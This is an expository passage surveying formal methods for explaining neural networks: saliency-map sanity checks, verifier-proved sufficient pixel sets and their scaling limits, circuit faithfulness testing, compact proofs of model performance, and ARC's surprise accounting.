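Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output towards the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map should look different. Maps made with plain gradients did change, but those made with guided backpropagation hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were randomised, and they still showed the outline of the object. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures.

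A map that stays the same when the network's weights are replaced can't explain why the trained network chose its class. A method passes the test if its maps change, but this is only weak evidence that they explain the choice. A program that used the weights only as the seed for random noise would also pass, because new weights would give new noise. The test also applies to a method as a whole, so it can't confirm or refute the map of one particular image.

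Later work both extended and weakened the result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most methods which send modified signals back through the network are insensitive to its later layers. But Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the original failures may come from the chosen tasks rather than the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out that strongly active parts of the lower layers stay strongly active when the upper layers are randomised, so even a good method should give a somewhat similar map. They also found that the usual similarity measures favour noisy maps. A failed test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the map should have changed.

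A verifier can check the claim that a set of pixels is sufficient for a prediction, because a single input could refute it. A saliency map alone contains no such claim.

### What a verifier decides

A *verifier* is a solver specialised for neural networks. It receives an image v, a set X of pixels and a radius ε, and tries to prove that

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c

holds for all images x that agree with v on X and differ from it by at most ε in every other pixel. Here c is the predicted class and f_c is its score. These images are the part of the ball around v in which the pixels in X keep their values.

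In the most common type of network, each neuron adds up weighted outputs of the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero. The quickest way to attempt a proof is to work out the lowest and highest value that every neuron can take. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

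h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b).

The score for class 1 is h₁ + h₂, and the score for class 2 is h₁ − h₂. Input a ranges from 0 to 0.7, and input b ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. At a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts class 1. The table shows what happens when one of these inputs varies over its range and the other stays at the value given here.

| Free input | h₁ | h₂ | Class 1 | Class 2 |
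|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| a | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.4 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

If b varies, the lowest score of class 1 is above the highest score of class 2, so b can be left out of the explanation. If a varies, the ranges overlap, so the calculation can't show whether a can be left out. (Gomes and colleagues print smaller upper limits for these two scores, but those ranges also overlap.) The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones because the calculation combines the extremes of h₁ and h₂ as if they were independent, although both depend on a.

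An exact verifier checks the two cases of h₂ separately. When a is at most 0.2, h₂ is zero and the two scores are equal, so class 1 is no longer ahead. Therefore a has to stay in the explanation.

Every neuron that can switch between its two cases doubles the number of combinations, so 30 such neurons give more than a billion. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but their running time still grows quickly. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measured this growth on networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Going from two hidden layers to four raised the total time to explain a fixed set of instances from 32 to 6,156 seconds on one data set, and from 10 to 3,318 seconds on another. The deletion algorithm needs one verifier query for each feature, and a small image of a digit has 784 features.

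Testers therefore set time limits. If the verifier runs out of time, or an approximate verifier such as the interval calculation above returns no answer, the program keeps the pixel. The explanation may then no longer be minimal, but it is still sufficient because the program drops a pixel only when it has a proof. A long explanation of a neural network can thus result from a complicated decision or from a weak verifier.

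### Giving the solver less to do

VeriX and its 2024 successor, VeriX+, send their queries to Marabou, an exact verifier. They save time by testing pixels in a good order and in batches. Other researchers have tried to make the individual queries easier.

Gomes and colleagues begin every query with the interval calculation. If that fails, they call an exact solver and use the intervals to simplify its constraints. A neuron whose total is always positive outputs that total, and one whose total is never positive outputs zero, so the solver doesn't have to consider separate cases for either. In the small network, h₁ is always positive, so the solver only has to split h₂ into cases. In the experiments, this removed between 32% and 68% of the case distinctions.

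The explanations are identical to those of an older method by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva that relies entirely on the solver. Both methods let the free features vary over their whole range, which is a stricter test than varying them within a small ball. The table gives the total time in seconds for some of the networks.

| Data | Instances | Network | Solver only | Intervals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
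| Sonar, 60 features | 21 | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 17 | 32 |
| Digits, 64 features | 180 | 4 layers of 16 | 1,511 | 351 |
| Digits, 64 features | 180 | 6 layers of 12 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST, 784 features | 20 | 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST, 784 features | 20 | 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

On the smaller networks, the preparation takes more time than it saves. On the last network, the reported time inside the solver fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. If that figure is right, nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds was spent computing the intervals and rewriting constraints, and better software might speed up both steps. But none of these networks has more than 16 neurons in a layer.

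Queiroz and colleagues instead divide the inputs by *domain slicing*, which cuts a feature's range in half and tests each half separately. The explanation holds if both halves pass, and a counterexample in either half refutes it. Slicing helps because some neurons stop switching between on and off within a half. In one of their examples, a neuron computes −a + 2b, with a between 0.2 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.5, so its total runs from −0.3 to 0.8. When b is in the upper half of its range, 0.35 or more, the total can't fall below zero, so the solver has one fewer case to consider.

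Slicing each further feature doubles the number of pieces, so Queiroz and colleagues sliced at most three features, which they chose at random. With four hidden layers, slicing three features cut the total time by 40% on the *Heart-Statlog* data and by 37% on *Australian*, but increased it by 35% on *Hepatitis*. With two hidden layers, slicing didn't save time on any of the five data sets. Slicing worked best where it removed the most case distinctions, so choosing the features better would probably help more than slicing more of them.

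### Discarding many pixels at once

Two pixels that can each be deleted alone may not be deletable together, just as the pit viper is still classified as a reptile without its tail or without its venom, but not without both. Deletion therefore normally has to finish one test before starting the next. *FAME* avoids this wait with a calculation that covers a whole group of pixels.

Its verifier doesn't pass plain intervals through the network. It computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class can get ahead of the predicted class, with a separate term for every pixel. This is a form of *abstract interpretation*, which replaces an exact calculation with a simpler one that is certain to enclose it. Let Bᵢ be the lead over class i that the bound guarantees when no pixel changes, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can take away from that lead. All the pixels in a group A may vary together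 if

Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢ for every rival class i, summed over all j in A.

The inequality resembles the one for naive Bayes models, except that each rival class has its own budget and the amount a freed pixel uses from each budget is only a bound. Finding the largest group of pixels to free is a knapsack problem with several weight limits, which is hard to solve exactly. The program therefore calculates the share of each budget that a pixel would use and ranks the pixels by their largest share. It frees the pixel with the smallest such share first, then the next, as long as no budget is exceeded. The example in the table has two rival classes, with budgets of 10 and 20.

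| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The program frees R and then P, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing Q too would bring the first total to 12, so Q stays fixed. In the experiments, this simple rule came, on average, within nine pixels of the best possible group.

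The bounds are loose if they have to allow for changes in every pixel at once, so the program computes them for images in which only a limited number of pixels differ from the original. It then frees a group of pixels, recalculates the bounds with those pixels free, and repeats this until no further group qualifies. After that, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time. The resulting explanation is sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to the approximate verifier. A final run of VeriX+ can remove any pixels that an exact verifier proves unnecessary.

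The next table compares average sizes, in pixels, and average times. The permitted change was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The averages exclude images for which no permitted change alters the prediction.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | Group method | Group method, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
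| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On three of the four networks, the group method found smaller sets than VeriX+ even without the exact step. This is possible because a minimal set is not always the smallest one, and VeriX+ fixes its testing order in advance. But on the fully connected network for traffic signs, the group method's sets were about 6% larger. On the convolutional network for traffic signs, the exact step took more than two minutes and left the average size unchanged, so its only benefit there was the guarantee.

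These networks are modest. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most frequent signs, with accuracies of 86% and 90%.

### Testing a smaller network in place of the original

Another approach shrinks the network instead of changing the search. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question, such as those whose outputs all stay close to 1. For each class, the merged network returns a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the lowest value for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest value for every other class, the explanation also holds for the original network.

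The merging itself may cause a failure on the merged network, so the program runs the original network on the counterexample. If the prediction changes there too, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the test on the slightly larger network. This procedure, called *abstraction and refinement*, ends with the same minimal set as ordinary deletion. If the user stops it early, the current set is already sufficient for the original network.

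The table gives the average time for a complete explanation and the average number of pixels left when a time limit stopped the search.

| Images | Full network | With merging | Time limit | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

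Under the time limits, merging made the explanations 31% to 54% smaller. Part of that gain is possible without refinement. On CIFAR-10, reducing the network once to 90% of its neurons left 311 pixels in the explanation, nearly as few as the full procedure. On MNIST, the best fixed reduction, to half the neurons, left 286 pixels, so gradual refinement clearly helped. Explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours on average.

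### Networks built to be explained

A designer can also choose an architecture that makes the search easy. A *neural additive model* gives every feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

With two classes, the sign of the total determines the prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smallest sufficient set is feasible to compute for such models. As in a linear model, a feature's importance is the most it can move the total towards the other class. But each fᵢ is an arbitrary curve, so a verifier has to find its lowest point within the ball.

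The program can rank the features without finding that point exactly. It narrows the range of possible drops for each feature, in parallel, until the ranges no longer overlap. It then frees features, starting with the least influential. Because the features are ranked, it can find the cut-off by repeated halving, which takes about ten queries for a thousand features, compared with a thousand for deletion.

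The table compares this with deletion that starts from the least sensitive features. It gives average numbers of features and average times.

| Data set | Smallest set | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 in 318 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

On *Breast Cancer*, deletion took 18 times as long and returned sets four times as large. On *Credit*, its sets were very close to the smallest size, and on *HELOC* it was faster. The method requires an additive model, which can't give two features a joint effect on the score. Single pixels mean little except in combination, so the method helps with tables rather than photographs.

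### How heuristic explanations fare

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* also checked explanations from Anchors and SIS on 100 images from each data set.

| Images | Anchors: sufficient | Anchors: time | SIS: sufficient | SIS: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.6 s | 22% | 323 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 1.2 s | 0% | 554 s |
| GTSRB | 17% | 0.1 s | 6% | 95 s |

Anchors is far faster than any of the exact methods, but SIS took longer on MNIST than the 122 seconds needed to compute the proved explanations.

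The failure rates are high even though these experiments test sufficiency only within a small ball, which excludes most of the counterexamples that a test over the whole input space would admit. The failures are partly due to the networks themselves, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to many pixels can alter an image classifier's prediction, and fixing only a few pixels leaves plenty of room for such changes. A person may be unable to tell this kind of counterexample from the original image. It refutes sufficiency, but it doesn't show that the heuristic picked the wrong part of the image.

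Bassan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by keeping their own algorithm for additive models and changing only one thing, replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations took 5 to 7 seconds instead of two to five minutes and were shorter, with 2.7 features instead of 3.8 on *Credit* and 3.0 instead of 5.6 on *HELOC*. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of the *Credit* explanations and 25% of the *HELOC* explanations as sufficient. Additive models are considered easy to interpret because a user can plot each feature's curve, but a plot is also based on samples and can miss a narrow dip that reverses the prediction.

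### The largest networks, and text

The largest network in the 2026 papers is ResNet-2B, which *FAME* explains in an appendix. It classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and has five convolutional and two fully connected layers, the first of which outputs 2,048 numbers. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of the group method freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The complete procedure, which adds tests of single pixels, freed a reported average of 241. Those tests can't return freed pixels to the explanation, so the two averages probably come from different images. With either average, the explanation contains more than half of the picture, and how much of that is necessary is unknown.

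Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the question is easier. Bassan's lecture slides, *Formal XAI*, give the largest networks verifiers could handle as fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million in 2023 to 2025, which is still too small for state-of-the-art models. Those figures are for verification in general, where a typical query is whether any change within a ball alters the prediction. An explanation needs many queries, and they get harder as the search goes on, because each pixel the program frees brings the remaining set closer to being insufficient. Loose bounds are useless near that point.

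There are some early results for text. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues (2021) computed sufficient sets of words for classifiers that judge whether a text of up to 100 words is favourable. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and the proof covers bounded changes to the numbers for words outside the set. The team also used the method to extend anchors until the anchors were sufficient. The networks were small, and none of the proofs described here concerns a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

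Bassan describes a method that goes further but gives up the proof. During training, a network learns to output a set of features along with its prediction, and the training penalises sets that are large or that fail to preserve the prediction when other features change. Researchers have tried this on the large image collection ImageNet and on two collections of text. More of the resulting sets passed a sufficiency check than of those produced by heuristic methods. But even the strictest version of the training searches for failures with a gradient-guided attack, which can miss some, so it doesn't prove that a set is sufficient.

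### What a small ball leaves out

The radii in these experiments are tiny compared with the ordinary variation in photographs. If brightness has 256 levels, a change of 0.05 is about 13 levels, and 0.01 is between two and three. For ResNet-2B the limit was two levels. A cloud passing over a traffic sign changes its pixels by more than that. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side turns some white pixels black, which is about twenty times the permitted change. A slight rotation, a raindrop on the lens or a different background also takes an image out of the ball.

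The pixels in the explanation are even more restricted because they must keep their exact values, which another photograph of the same sign will almost never match. An anchor for a table of loan applicants is a rule that readers can apply to other people, but a set of pixels proved within a small ball applies to hardly any image except slightly altered copies of the original.

A pixel outside the explanation may still be important, even though it can vary by ε without changing the prediction. Suppose the explanation of an 8 leaves out the strokes that close its left side. The proof covers turning those white pixels slightly grey, but not erasing them, which would turn the 8 into a 3.

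If no change within the ball can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels. Enlarging the ball can only add counterexamples, so the smallest sufficient set stays the same size or grows. The length of such an explanation therefore depends on the radius as well as the network, and lengths are comparable only if the radius is the same.

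## Explanations of a network's internal workings

A sufficient set of pixels shows which part of an image is enough for a prediction, but not how the network gets from those pixels to the class. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to find this out by reverse-engineering the trained weights. They often explain a behaviour by identifying a *circuit*, a part of the network that they claim carries it out. A circuit can consist of single neurons, filters in a convolutional network, or attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text.

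A circuit resembles a sufficient set, but it consists of network components instead of features. Researchers claim that these components are enough to produce the behaviour being explained, and they usually test this claim on a sample of inputs.

### Testing a circuit on samples

To test a circuit, a tester overwrites the outputs of all components outside it, a step known as *patching* or *ablation*. These components can't simply be removed, because the circuit receives signals from them. The replacement values may be zeros, averages over a sample, or the components' values on another input. The circuit counts as *faithful* if the patched network's output stays close to the original output across the sample.

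Whether a circuit passes a test can depend on the values used to replace the components outside it. Suppose a network outputs a + b, and a researcher claims that the component computing a is the whole circuit. On the sampled inputs, b is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Replacing b with zero changes the output by at least 4, while replacing it with its average changes the output by at most 1. With a tolerance of 1, the circuit fails the first test and passes the second. The result also depends on which inputs are sampled, since an input with b = 9 would make the circuit fail both tests.

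*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) discusses a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom threw the ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the test checks only how the circuit picks the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name is due. The paper found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in such choices. It also cautions against grading automatic circuit finders by their overlap with a published circuit if the researchers who found that circuit used a different kind of replacement.

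An average score can also hide failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested this circuit and two others from the literature on the inputs where each circuit's output differed most from the model's. The circuit for names failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs. Looking for the worst cases makes a sampled test stricter, but the test still can't rule out failures on inputs outside the sample.

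### Circuits with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with continuous ranges and use a neural network verifier to check them. Let f(z) be the network's output for the input z, and let f_C(z | α) be the output when the circuit C runs normally and all other components have the fixed values α. A circuit is *input-robust* if

|f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a sample input,

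where δ is the permitted error. Here the input varies and the replacement values stay the same. A circuit is *patching-robust* if

|f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the other components can produce on inputs within ε of x.

Now the sample input x stays the same and the replacement values vary.

To check input-robustness, the program places the full network next to a copy reduced to the circuit and feeds both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the two networks receive separate inputs, and the full network supplies the replacement values for the copy. To find a circuit, the program applies the deletion algorithm to the network's components, working backwards from the last layer.

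Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small image networks. Three classify digits, traffic signs and objects, respectively. The fourth, for the TaxiNet data, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. Each circuit had to account for three images. For comparison, they also ran a sampling version of the algorithm, which compared outputs only on those three images and used zeros as replacement values. The table shows how many of the circuits found by sampling were input-robust.

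| Data | Components in the network | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Proved circuit: average size | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

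(For MNIST, the paper gives the number of components as 31 in some places and 34 in others. The layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which add up to 34.)

On every data set, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, and a proved circuit needed only about one to three more components on average. Sampling took less than a third of a second, though. Three images are also a very weak test, and a sampling method that also tried altered images might have avoided many of the failures.

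The failure rate also depends on the radius ε and the measure of error. On MNIST, 46% of the sampled circuits were robust for ε = 0.005, 19.2% for the table's value of 0.01, and none for 0.05. At 0.05, the proved circuits contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they hardly narrowed down where the computation takes place. The table's test limits the change in the correct class's score. When Hadad and colleagues required only that this class keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust. Many circuits that fail the stricter test may therefore distort the score without changing the predicted class.

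For patching-robustness, they compared circuits found with zeros and with averages.

| Data | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with averages | Average size with zeros | Average size of proved circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

These percentages exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time. On CIFAR-10, those were 31% of the total, so the true share of circuits found with zeros that are robust could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

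On MNIST, the circuits proved patching-robust were smaller than those found using zeros as replacement values. Patching takes its replacement values from images very similar to x, so the rest of the network still supplies nearly the same information, which helps explain the smaller circuits. If ε were zero, the replacement values would equal the originals, and a circuit with no components would pass. Proving patching-robustness for a small ε is therefore weak evidence that the circuit produces the network's output by itself.

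### What counts as a minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two yes-or-no inputs, p and q, and six components:

v₁ = q, v₂ = v₃ = p, v₄ = v₅ = p ⊕ q, v₆ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the duplicates cancel out, so the output is q. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs q for every input when the components outside it are set to zero.

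| Kind of minimality | Example | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Removing at least one particular component, such as v₁, breaks it |
| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | v₂, v₄ | No smaller part of it is faithful |
| Cardinally minimal | v₁ | No faithful circuit has fewer components |

The last two correspond to minimal and smallest sufficient sets. The locally minimal circuit still contains two unnecessary components, v₂ and v₃, because removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful. Deletion misses this because adding a component can break a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to v₁ does. The same difficulty arose for explanations that only have to reach a certain precision.

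Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of deletion returns a subset-minimal circuit if three conditions hold. The circuit must satisfy both robustness guarantees at once, the range of inputs that supplies the replacement values must include the range over which the input varies, and any values that different components can take separately must also be able to occur together. The last condition is very hard to meet in a network with several layers. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so first-layer values from one image will rarely occur together with second-layer values from another. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about ordinary networks.

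The same conditions lead to a hitting-set relation like the one for features. The counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a *blocking set*, a set of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. On the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three neurons to calculate a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. All the circuits they found were at or above this bound, and some matched it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the matching circuits are the smallest, because the bound depends on the same demanding condition.

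*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit remains stable when the set of concept examples used to find it changes within stated limits. This addresses the dependence on a sample, but a stable circuit can still be an incomplete account of the network, and the paper warns against reading its certificates as complete accounts.

### Compact proofs

A researcher who understands how a network performs a task should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs the task well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound b on the network's accuracy. They also prove that this bound holds for any network the program receives. The proof for a particular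 network consists of this general argument and a record of the program's run on that network.

They judge the explanation by two measures: the length of the proof, which they estimate by counting arithmetic operations, and the tightness of the bound, meaning how close b comes to the true accuracy. A good explanation should do well on both, since it is easy to do well on only one. A program can return 0% without any computation, or it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy.

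The test case was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

According to the explanation, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

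| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If no smaller number causes a wrong answer on its own, a mixture of them won't either. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. With further savings, it needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

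Proofs that use the whole explanation avoid even these checks by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. In an ordinary test, someone has to choose whether to replace the omitted parts with zeros or averages. Pessimal ablation instead uses the values that would reduce the network's performance most, so the resulting lower bound on accuracy can be far below the true accuracy.

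The refinement in the last row uses knowledge of the network to improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the program must find the minimum of f + g, where both terms depend on a quantity y. If y = 1, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. If y = 2, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. The true minimum is 9. Minimising each term separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which is too low because it combines f from the second case with g from the first. But g depends mostly on y, so the program can first add g's average in each case to f, which gives 10 in both cases. Since g can fall at most 1 below its average, the bound is then 9.

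Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter in networks that fitted the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. So tightness is a reasonable but noisy measure of whether an explanation is accurate.

The proofs are hard to extend to larger networks mainly because small approximation errors accumulate in the bound. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and a simple pattern approximates each one well. But the proof has to allow for the worst combination of the four errors, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound becomes useless. In practice such errors mostly don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why. They also concede that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into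 the network.

### Rival explanations of one network

Compact proofs were more informative in a case where researchers disagreed. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. A network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that networks trained on tasks like this represent the permutations as matrices and multiply them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into *cosets*, which are classes such as all the permutations that move the first object to third place.

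Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found structure absent from both earlier accounts. In their explanation, the weights encode a small set of vectors, and each permutation only reorders them. The main example has five vectors, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. If a network follows this pattern exactly, it treats all pairs of permutations alike, so one run is enough to check its answers to all 14,400 inputs.

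No trained network follows the pattern exactly, so the program builds an idealised network that does and calculates how far its correct answer leads the others. It then calculates how much of that lead the real network's deviations could remove. If the lead is 8 and the deviations can remove at most 5, the real network must also be right. If they could remove up to 9, the proof fails for that input, though the network may still be right.

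| Basis of the proof | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Revised explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that a different 45 did not fit the new explanation. Some of these lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others a quantity that should have been the same for all pairs varied. The 55 networks that did fit had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the whole of the overall average, so the bounds for the other 45 were essentially zero. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so those properties alone could not have been used to tell the two groups apart.

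The revised explanation also shows why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, which the first account left unexplained. The kind learned more often needs five vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

The bound of zero doesn't refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning the verbal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that those choices may have been too pessimistic. They think the explanation is correct about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound only weak evidence against it.

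Tests that alter parts of a network have the opposite weakness, because a wrong explanation can pass them. The coset paper had supported its explanation with such tests. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. Failing these tests can still count strongly against an explanation.

Later work has applied compact proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. It looks for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which is the minimum because any proof has to take every weight into account. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the key bottleneck for larger models as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by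 hand. It explores addressing this with crosscoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a model's internal signals down into simpler features.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run. The reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including incidental ones. Proving that things are unrelated is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although the digits show no sign of a pattern that would make this false.

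ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no such pattern until someone points one out. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that one in ten is zero. ARC calls this kind of argument a "heuristic explanation" or a "heuristic argument". For a network, it is a formal argument about how the network's structure leads to some behaviour, and it concludes with a numerical estimate. The second name avoids confusion with the heuristic explanations that LIME and SHAP produce, which summarise a model's behaviour on altered inputs. Neither kind is a proof, but the assumptions in ARC's argument are explicit, and anyone who finds further structure can revise the estimate.

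For the transformer that picks the largest of several numbers, ARC produced a heuristic argument similar to the second proof in the table by Gross and colleagues. The argument estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates of accuracy are much closer to the true value than the proved bounds are.

A method that permits guesses needs some way to tell good arguments from bad ones. *Surprise accounting* measures the quality of an argument in bits:

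total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, with one bit for each choice between two equally likely options. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if we accept the explanation. The two terms play the same roles as proof length and tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

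ARC illustrates this with an electronic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight yes-or-no inputs feed both an upper and a lower half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The output is TRUE for all 256 input combinations, and the task is to explain why.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
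| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

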